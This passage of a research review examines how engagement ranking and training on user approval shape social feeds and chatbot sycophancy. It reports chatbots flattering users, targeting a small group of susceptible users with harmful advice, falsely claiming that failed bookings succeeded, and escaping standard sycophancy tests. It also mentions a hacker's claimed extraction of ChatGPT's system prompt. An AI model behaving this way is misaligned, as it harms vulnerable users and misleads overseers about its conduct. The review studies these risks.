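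| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or other out-groups | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The last two rows bear directly on Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, yet users wanted the political tweets it chose less than those in the chronological timeline. Over all topics, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. The audit therefore supports the claim that engagement ranking serves users badly on politics, but not the broader claim that it is useless to them.

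Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed at about the same level, so people apparently want some of the unpleasant content in political feeds even on reflection.

People often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and writers may have learned what it rewards. The algorithm therefore influences the chronological feed too, and the two feeds differ less than they would without that influence. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users generally. A smaller French-led audit, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found that the algorithm amplified tweets from far-left friends of far-left participants by about 22 per cent. It had only 51 far-left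 participants, so the true figure could plausibly be from 5 to 43 per cent.

### Experiments on political attitudes

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested on Facebook and Instagram whether a feed changes people after they stop reading it, which an audit of tweets can't show. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports on 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, Facebook showed some of them less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. The share of such content fell to 36 per cent, compared with 54 per cent in the control group. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably, including affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

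With the new mix, people became more likely to engage with each like-minded post they still saw. Politics was also a small part of what they saw, with civic content making up about 7 per cent of a typical user's feed.

A companion experiment replaced the algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. The switch changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026).

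These results are evidence against feeds having large, quickly reversible effects on everyone, but they don't rule out small effects. Nyhan and colleagues can exclude changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and later experiments mostly found effects of that size or smaller. Switching an algorithm off may also not undo the effects it had while it was on.

Gauthier and colleagues tested the latter possibility on X in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and analysed them separately by the feed they had used before. Among previous users of the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations. For instance, 41 per cent of those who switched lacked a positive view of the Ukrainian president afterwards,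 compared with 33 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party allegiance.

The asymmetry probably arose because the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, which remained in their feeds after it was switched off. Among users who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0 per cent of the rest. A feed can therefore affect what people see later by changing whom they follow, even if it doesn't directly change their beliefs about the world.

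These results may not apply to other users or platforms. Only about a quarter of participants had used the chronological feed before the study, and people who turn off a default may differ from those who leave it on. The direction of the shift is also specific to X, whose algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional news outlets. Another platform, or X under different management, might push people the other way or not at all.

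More recent experiments have used browser extensions, which reorder a feed on the user's own computer without the platform's cooperation. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used one to move posts expressing partisan animosity up or down on X. Moving them down for ten days made people feel about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some of the rankings favoured posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one added news from a range of credible outlets.

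The gap between participants' feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by an average of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as it normally widens in the United States in two and a half years. But the effect on the main index was only 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 51st. That effect was statistically significant, but the index was one of ten outcomes tested, and seven of them showed no significant change. The effects of all five rankings were in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and rose by 0.32 on X, which suggests that X's own ranking was not maximizing time spent. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, so people don't necessarily enjoy a feed that makes them less hostile.

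The evidence for a short-term effect is even weaker on video platforms. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes three experiments on a YouTube-like site in which slanted recommendations of videos about gun policy and the minimum wage did little to polarise viewers.

### How much of the loop researchers have shown

Worries about engagement ranking usually concern a complete feedback loop in which people click on what they agree with, the platform shows them more of it, their beliefs shift, and they click even more selectively. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) split this loop into three links and looked for evidence on each in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*.

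The link from engagement to recommendations is the best established, as expected, since recommenders are designed to respond to users. In tests, bots that watch a certain kind of video on YouTube or TikTok are recommended more of it. Unlike people, bots don't get bored or change their minds, so these tests can exaggerate how far recommendations would lead a real person.

Experiments on X have considerably improved the evidence since 2023 on how recommendations affect beliefs. The average effects are small, but a few people may have changed a lot, and no experiment has yet followed people for the years over which a political outlook forms.

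The link from beliefs back to engagement is the least certain. People tend to prefer what they agree with, but usually only weakly, and committed partisans often read the other side as well. Most studies show only a correlation, because establishing causation would require an experimenter to change people's beliefs and then see what they clicked on.

The links in the feedback loop are hard to put together because each study measures something different. If one study finds that clicks affect the political slant of a feed and another finds that angry posts affect feelings about opponents, the two findings don't show a loop. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani suggest using a single measure throughout. To study violent extremism on a video site, for example, researchers would rate how extreme each video is and use that rating in separate experiments on what people watch, what the site recommends and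 what viewers come to think.

Two studies come closer to showing a feedback loop. Gauthier and colleagues traced a path from the feed to the accounts people follow, and from there to later feeds. However, they found that opinions changed only when people switched feeds in one direction, and they didn't test whether those opinions made people engage differently. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which a ranking that rewarded engagement and was tailored to each group increased polarisation between audiences and the consumption of extreme items. This is direct evidence that the two features can reinforce each other, but because the ranking was built for the experiment, the results can't show how strong the effect is on a commercial platform.

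None of the field experiments measures how creators respond to a change in ranking. When a platform or a browser extension changes the feeds of a few thousand people, everyone else's feed stays the same, and so does the reward for posting. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would have a larger effect if a whole platform adopted them, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write differently. That is plausible, but testing it would require changing the ranking for an entire country or language community and comparing posts there with posts elsewhere.

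## How users' approval trains chatbots

A social media feed selects from existing posts, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer each time. If a developer trains a chatbot on users' approval, users' reactions can change what it writes without human creators having to adapt.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is going to put his savings into a food truck, and asks for its opinion. The chatbot could praise his courage, or it could point out that he has forgotten the cost of permits and repairs. If he prefers the praise, he can give it a thumbs up, or pick it if the app shows him both answers side by side. His feedback may affect what the chatbot tells the next person who plans to buy a food truck, depending on how the developer uses it.

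### From a reaction to a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it to imitate a broad set of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. People write some of these answers and existing models write others. If the answers are too agreeable, the model can learn a preference for agreement at this stage, before any user has rated its responses.

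In the next stage, reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers by combining several reward signals. These signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models), and whether users like it.

A reward model learns to predict what users would like from records of which answers people preferred, but those records don't include people's reasons. A user who preferred an answer that praised him may have liked it because it was kind, because it was clearly written or because it agreed with him. If answers that agree with the user win often enough, the reward model will give points for agreement, whatever people's reasons were.

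How much this matters depends on the weight of each signal. Suppose the honest answer about the food truck scores 0.8 on a main signal for quality and 0.4 on predicted approval, while the praise scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share w of the total, the scores are

honest answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

praise: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The honest answer scores higher than the praise as long as the weight w is below 0.375. A developer could raise w from zero to 0.2 without changing which answer scores higher, but raising it again to 0.4 would give the praise 0.66 and the honest answer 0.64. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

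Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests and safety checks and has experienced staff chat with the model. It then A/B tests the model on a small share of users. This test can also favor agreement, because if people rate praise more highly, the version that praises more will look like the better product.

OpenAI has confirmed that it uses all of these steps, including training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anthropic has confirmed that it trained Claude 2 with a reward model based partly on human comparisons, and Meta's researchers have reported training on heart reactions. OpenAI mentions side-by-side choices only as a way to test models, although press reports describe them as training data too.

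### What annotators preferred in 2023

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic investigated whether the human judgements used to train chatbots favoured agreement with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for helpfulness and had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

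Training can turn a small edge like that into a strong habit. In the standard theory of RLHF, a number λ sets the penalty for straying from the original model. Fully optimising against the reward model then changes the odds of answer A over answer B to

new odds = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B))/λ)

If people prefer the agreeable answer 56 per cent of the time, its score under the Bradley-Terry formula is 0.24 higher than the other answer's. With λ = 0.1, a chatbot that initially gave both answers equally often would, at the theoretical optimum, give the agreeable one about 92 per cent of the time. Real training stops short of that optimum, and real answers differ in many ways at once, so experiments are needed to find out what happens in practice.

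Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised answers against Claude 2's reward model. In one test, a chatbot wrote up to 32 answers to each prompt and the reward model picked the best. Picking from more answers made the chatbot less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or go along with a user's attribution of a poem to the wrong poet. But the same reward model picked even less sycophantic answers when the conversation it scored began with a request for truthfulness. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the chatbot went along with more of the wrong attributions and tailored its feedback on arguments more to whether the user liked them. The chatbot was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had probably contributed.

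The team also collected 266 common misconceptions and generated persuasive answers that agreed with each. The reward model scored these above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves and weren't allowed to look anything up, so their mistakes show that people can fail to spot a persuasive falsehood, which is a different problem from enjoying flattery.

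### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By OpenAI's own account, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and it added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, much as two modest increases in w do in the food truck example. The company still considers thumbs ratings useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but it acknowledged that they can favour agreeable answers. It also found that memory sometimes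 made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally did.

The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while and the Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

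The A/B test was probably weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also one of the measures in the test. A model trained to win approval will tend to win it in a test too, whether or not its answers have improved. This problem applied less to the expert testers, who judged by a different standard.

By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

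The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the instructions from before and after the rollback, and that the earlier ones told the model to "match the user's vibe". His evidence was a post on X, but if he was right, training accounts for less of the flattery than OpenAI's posts suggest.

OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, a second post gave more detail, describing the combination of changes. The two explanations are compatible, but they don't make clear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. The first post treats the ratings as a normal part of training, while the second describes them as an additional signal that came with this update.

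OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce even subtle updates. These measures should make it easier to catch a sycophantic model, but they don't remove users' approval from training, and the company said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is probably a better measure than a thumbs up, since the man with the food truck may feel differently once he has to pay for repairs. But someone whose chatbot has persuaded him that he is a misunderstood genius could stay satisfied for a long time.

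### Press reports on "user signals"

In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) gave users' reactions a larger role than OpenAI had. According to passages quoted in ziyunli's online notes on the article, GPT-4o did well with users largely because OpenAI had trained it on their choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT asked for millions of times a day. People involved in the training said the company called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

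Early versions that OpenAI trained heavily on these choices did not improve much on its internal tests of science and reasoning. But GPT-4o's popularity led engineers to keep using the signals in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe. OpenAI's two posts mention internal discussions of sycophancy but no such warnings.

If this is accurate, users' approval and the model's ability on hard problems could change independently, so rising approval can't be taken as a sign of better answers. The separation isn't necessarily a fault, because people can reasonably prefer the more pleasant of two equally capable chatbots. Fortune (2026) reported that some users valued GPT-4o enough to protest when OpenAI withdrew it.

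At the start of December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT in response to competition from Google. Newsday, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that his memo called for more work on speed, reliability and personalization. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* quoted another phrase from the Journal's reporting, "better use of user signals", and took it to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if its models became more sycophantic. The phrase could equally refer to the company's plan to put more weight on long-term satisfaction. Seven months after the rollback, Altman evidently still saw users' reactions as a way to improve the product, but the reports don't establish how training changed as a result.

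### Chatbots that single out susceptible users

A chatbot can do well on average across users while harming a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training chatbots on the approval of simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with the updated version.

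At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was misbehaving in all four settings that the researchers tried:

- In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged things like drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted to hear that these were fine.
- When its booking tool failed, it claimed that the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
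- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the risks.
- In political conversations, it agreed even with extreme views.

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every user would reward a therapy chatbot for bad advice, so they made most users in that setting prefer good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users would reward bad advice, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still treating the others appropriately.

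Such a small group can be enough because the chatbot loses no approval by behaving well towards everyone else. Suppose that encouraging a bad habit raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 6. A chatbot that can't tell these users apart raises its average rating by encouraging the habit only if more than two-thirds of users are gameable. Once it can, it raises its average by encouraging the habit in just the gameable users, however few there are.

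In the main experiment, the chatbot could see a description of each user, and those of gameable users called them gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. In a variation without this clue, the descriptions differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to tell them apart by colour. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to work out during the conversation which kind of user it had. It often got this wrong, behaving harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with other users. Half the users in that test were gameable, so these percentages don't apply to the 2 per cent case.

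Standard tests would probably not have caught the problem. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often stayed the same even after training on gameable users alone, and when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's. If a chatbot misbehaved in every conversation with 2 per cent of users and in no others, a reviewer reading 100 random conversations would find about two bad ones. An A/B test would make the chatbot look better, since the users it harmed would rate it more highly. Reading the chatbot's reasoning wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem either. When the researchers had a chatbot reason before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

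Attempts to fix the problem had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and began steering users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

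The main limitation is that the users were language models following instructions. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed. The experiment shows that this kind of training can teach a chatbot to find and exploit a small group of users who reward harmful answers. It does not measure how many real people reward such answers or how often a commercial chatbot would exploit them.

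Real feedback is also much sparser. The simulated users rated every answer, whereas Meta's users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand. If 2 per cent of users were gameable and left hearts as often as everyone else, they would give hearts to one message in 50,000. That would still be 20,000 hearts per billion messages, which might be enough for the same thing to happen at a large company. The researchers used simulations because testing this on real people would mean giving some of them harmful advice.

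### Measurements in 2026

A useful test of sycophancy has to distinguish flattery from justified agreement. If the man with the food truck says he will need a permit, a chatbot that agrees with him is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses or fails to challenge something it should have corrected or qualified.

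A team at Meta built a set of 3,298 messages from invented users and labelled each user's claim as, for example, false or disputed. The model being tested answers one message at a time. Another language model rates each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly agreeing, and labels any agreement as appropriate or inappropriate. This grader matched human verdicts on about 92 per cent of 299 examples, and on 93 per cent of a further 99.

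The team also ran the grader on three collections of human comparisons, including HH-RLHF, the one Sharma and colleagues had sampled.

| Collection | Who compared the answers | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
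| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

People preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. This is a weaker pattern than people simply rewarding flattery. But the three collections differed widely on moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong. Chatbot Arena's voters preferred the more agreeable answer to these by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena's voters choose between answers on a public site, so they are probably the closest of the three groups to ChatGPT users who pick between two answers.

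Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three families of open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, after every stage of training. The tests covered giving up a correct answer under pressure, agreeing with the user's opinions and protecting the user's self-image. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, the models were already at least 92 per cent as sycophantic as they were after preference training.

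The largest later increase also came outside preference training, in a further stage that rewards answers software can check. The model OLMo 3 sided with users' opinions 81.8 per cent of the time after preference training and 93.5 per cent after this further stage.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may matter more than users' preferences. That is fair for these models, but none of them had anything like ChatGPT's stream of reactions to learn from. The two causes are also hard to separate completely, because developers sometimes use existing chatbots to write the examples for supervised fine-tuning, as OpenAI does. A new model may therefore pick up habits that an older one acquired from people's approval.

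Developers also use language models in place of human judges, and the instructions to these judges can encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than that of versions trained to play down the same values. The researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to increase agreement, and values chosen at random sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it.

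Personalization had the largest effect of the three causes that Meta's researchers measured. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. An earlier conversation with a different invented user also raised it, while a long neutral text slightly lowered it. The users were synthetic and each model answered only one message, so the figure may differ in real use. But the models' weights did not change, so a chatbot could pass a sycophancy test before release and become more agreeable as it collects information about its user. To catch this, a developer would have to test the chatbot with the kinds of memories and past conversations that real users build up.

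## What users reward in a chatbot, and how it changes them

Training on approval makes a chatbot more sycophantic only if people prefer sycophantic answers. How much harm that does depends on whether the answers change what people think or do. Two teams tested both points in large experiments and reached nearly opposite conclusions, largely because they studied different kinds of decisions and compared sycophantic chatbots with different baselines.

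### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorse what a user has done or plans to do. It used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature. On the advice requests, the models endorsed the user's action much more often than human advisers, who did so in 39 per cent of cases. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful acts.

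These figures are easy to misread. The paper's summary reports that the models gave 49 per cent more endorsements than people did, but this appears to be an average of gaps in percentage points. On the advice requests, a gap of 48 points would put the models at 87 per cent, more than double the human rate. The figures for advice and harmful acts also count only replies that explicitly took a side. A typical model took a side on 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts, and explicit endorsements made up roughly a tenth of all its replies. Some of its other replies endorsed the act implicitly, such as by answering the user's question without commenting on the plan.

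The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts, and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o. All participants then rated how right they had been, and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows the difference the sycophantic replies made to these ratings, which were on a scale from 1 to 7.

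| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone of reply varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, supposed author of reply varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, and those who discussed their own quarrel were 13 per cent more inclined to use the chatbot again. Neither a warm, chatty tone nor being told that a human had written the reply made a detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

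The comparison chatbot wasn't neutral, however. In the live chat described in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version of GPT-4o was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Suppose that people who consult nobody would rate their willingness to make amends at 5. A difference of 0.49 could mean that only the sycophantic version had an effect, lowering the rating to 4.51, or that only the disapproving version did, raising it to 5.49. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

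Some of the people who became surer of themselves in the live chat may have been correct. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous quarrels, such as leaving someone out, and nobody had established who was in the right. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of distorted judgement because Reddit readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the participants in those experiments had no real relationship at stake.

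People whom the disapproving chatbot had criticised over their own quarrel also rated their likelihood of returning only about 0.6 points lower on the seven-point scale. A company could probably make its chatbot franker without losing most of its users. But a small preference can still have a large effect if a developer trains on it heavily, as the arithmetic of RLHF shows.

### Advice about money, risk and sharing

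In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments, working out a tax bill and deciding how much tedious counting to take on, and most paid according to what participants chose. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. Some then decided immediately, some first talked to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, and some talked to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

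The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77 per cent for the version with the extra instruction. To measure the effect on decisions, the researchers compared the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. The two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, while the more sycophantic one left it about the same.

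The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the effect was statistically clear in only ten. It seemed to widen the gap in only one task, deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee. The narrowing surprised most experts. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82 per cent had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

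A chatbot that mostly agrees with someone can still change his mind, because he may already know the arguments on his own side. If the man with the food truck hears five reasons to go ahead, he has probably thought of most of them. If he also hears three reasons to wait, and two are new to him, he may end up more cautious than he was. Conlon and Schwardmann favour this kind of explanation. In support, they found that the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer, and that the gap narrowed least where the chatbot's reasons were most one-sided.

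For tasks without a right answer, it is harder to say whether people chose better. Making a generous person and a stingy one more alike isn't obviously an improvement for either. People did become more confident in their choices, but participants in the quarrel experiments also became more confident, and the researchers there counted that as a harm.

### How both results can hold

The experiments agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Of Conlon and Schwardmann's two chatbots, the more sycophantic one left people closer to their original leanings, the direction the quarrel experiments would predict. The disagreement is over whether an ordinary chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot, and only Conlon and Schwardmann had a group without one.

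The topic probably matters as well. Someone deciding how to invest a few dollars has little reason to resent a good counterargument, whereas someone who has fallen out with her sister has her self-image to protect and may not know what her sister would say in reply. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could do more harm where a decision touches on people's identity or ego. But their participants faced real consequences in most tasks, while Cheng and colleagues mainly asked people what they intended to do, and people who say they won't apologise may still do so later.

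The findings on what people prefer are also compatible, because the two studies compared different things. People preferred endorsement to condemnation in Cheng and colleagues' study, and slightly preferred the usual amount of agreement to more of it in Conlon and Schwardmann's. Participants in the second study rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again for a later task, though that difference could be due to chance. Which model they had talked to made more difference, with GPT-5.2 users about 5 percentage points more likely than GPT-4o users to choose the same chatbot again.

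If people like agreement most at about the level chatbots now provide, their approval will tend to keep sycophancy where it is rather than drive it higher. Tests of existing models are consistent with this. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of the models gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but the upward trend from 2024 onwards was slight and may be due to chance. Even if the trend is real, at that rate the average model would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction.

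That comparison covers only first replies to strangers, so it leaves out memory and user profiles, which Meta's researchers found increase inappropriate agreement. It could also easily miss a short-lived version like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025. An average preference can hide a minority who want much more agreement than everyone else, and a chatbot that adapts to each user could give that minority the agreement they want.

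None of these experiments lasted more than about an hour, so they can't show what happens to someone who talks to the same chatbot every evening for months.

### How selective agreement can mislead a rational person

In the most alarming reports, people became convinced of something outlandish over long conversations, for example that they had made a great mathematical discovery or were living in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026). A collection of cases can't show how common such delusions are, or whether the same people would have developed them without a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether a chatbot's agreement alone could lead a perfectly logical person astray.

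In their model, a user is unsure whether something is true, such as whether a vaccine is safe. Suppose that it is. Each round of the conversation then has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she thinks it 70 per cent likely that the vaccine is dangerous, she says so with a probability of 70 per cent.
2. The chatbot draws two facts at random. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing away from it.
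3. The chatbot passes on one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.

With these numbers, each fact multiplies or divides her odds that the vaccine is dangerous by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If she starts at even odds, she has to hear 12 more misleading facts than accurate ones to become at least 99 per cent sure that it is. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral. With an impartial chatbot, her chance of ever becoming that sure is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8 per cent.

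Now suppose that the chatbot always picks the more agreeable fact but never makes one up. If she says that the vaccine is dangerous, it can support her unless both facts point to the truth, so she hears a misleading fact with a probability of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If she says that it is safe, she hears one only when both facts are misleading, with a probability of 0.4² = 0.16. If p is her belief that the vaccine is dangerous, her overall chance of hearing a misleading fact is

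0.64p + 0.16(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this comes to 40 per cent, the same as with an impartial chatbot. When p is above about 0.71, the figure is more than half, and the conversation tends to push her further into error. Three misleading facts in a row would take her from 50 to 77 per cent, past that point, even though everything the chatbot told her was true.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of several levels of sycophancy. When the chatbot could invent facts, catastrophic spirals became more common as the share of sycophantic replies rose, reaching half of all conversations. Limiting the chatbot to true facts made spirals rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. A chatbot that invented facts at random misled fewer people than one that invented facts to please them, so the feedback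 between user and chatbot adds to the harm of the falsehoods.

Warning the user helped only partly. In another version, she knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often. If it invents facts to please her in most of its replies, she soon notices and stops relying on it. It is harder for her to detect moderate sycophancy, or a chatbot that pleases her by choosing which true facts to tell her. Chat transcripts provide some real-life support for this, showing that two men whose delusions made the news came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but kept spiralling.

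The unwarned user is "rational" only in the sense that she reasons perfectly from the false premise that the chatbot is impartial. She also has no other source of information for 100 rounds. A real person might ask a doctor, or mention the idea to a friend who laughs at it, and either could bring her back below the point where the conversation starts to work against her. The model therefore suggests that isolation makes agreement more dangerous, but it can't be used to estimate how many people will develop delusions.

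It also shows how a chatbot could help users on average and still seriously harm some of them. When a user states the correct view, the chatbot that selects true facts gives an accurate one 84 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for an impartial chatbot. Most users might therefore reach the truth sooner, while a minority become certain of a falsehood. An experiment that reported only average accuracy, or average movement towards the middle, could miss that minority.

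### Attachment and goodbyes

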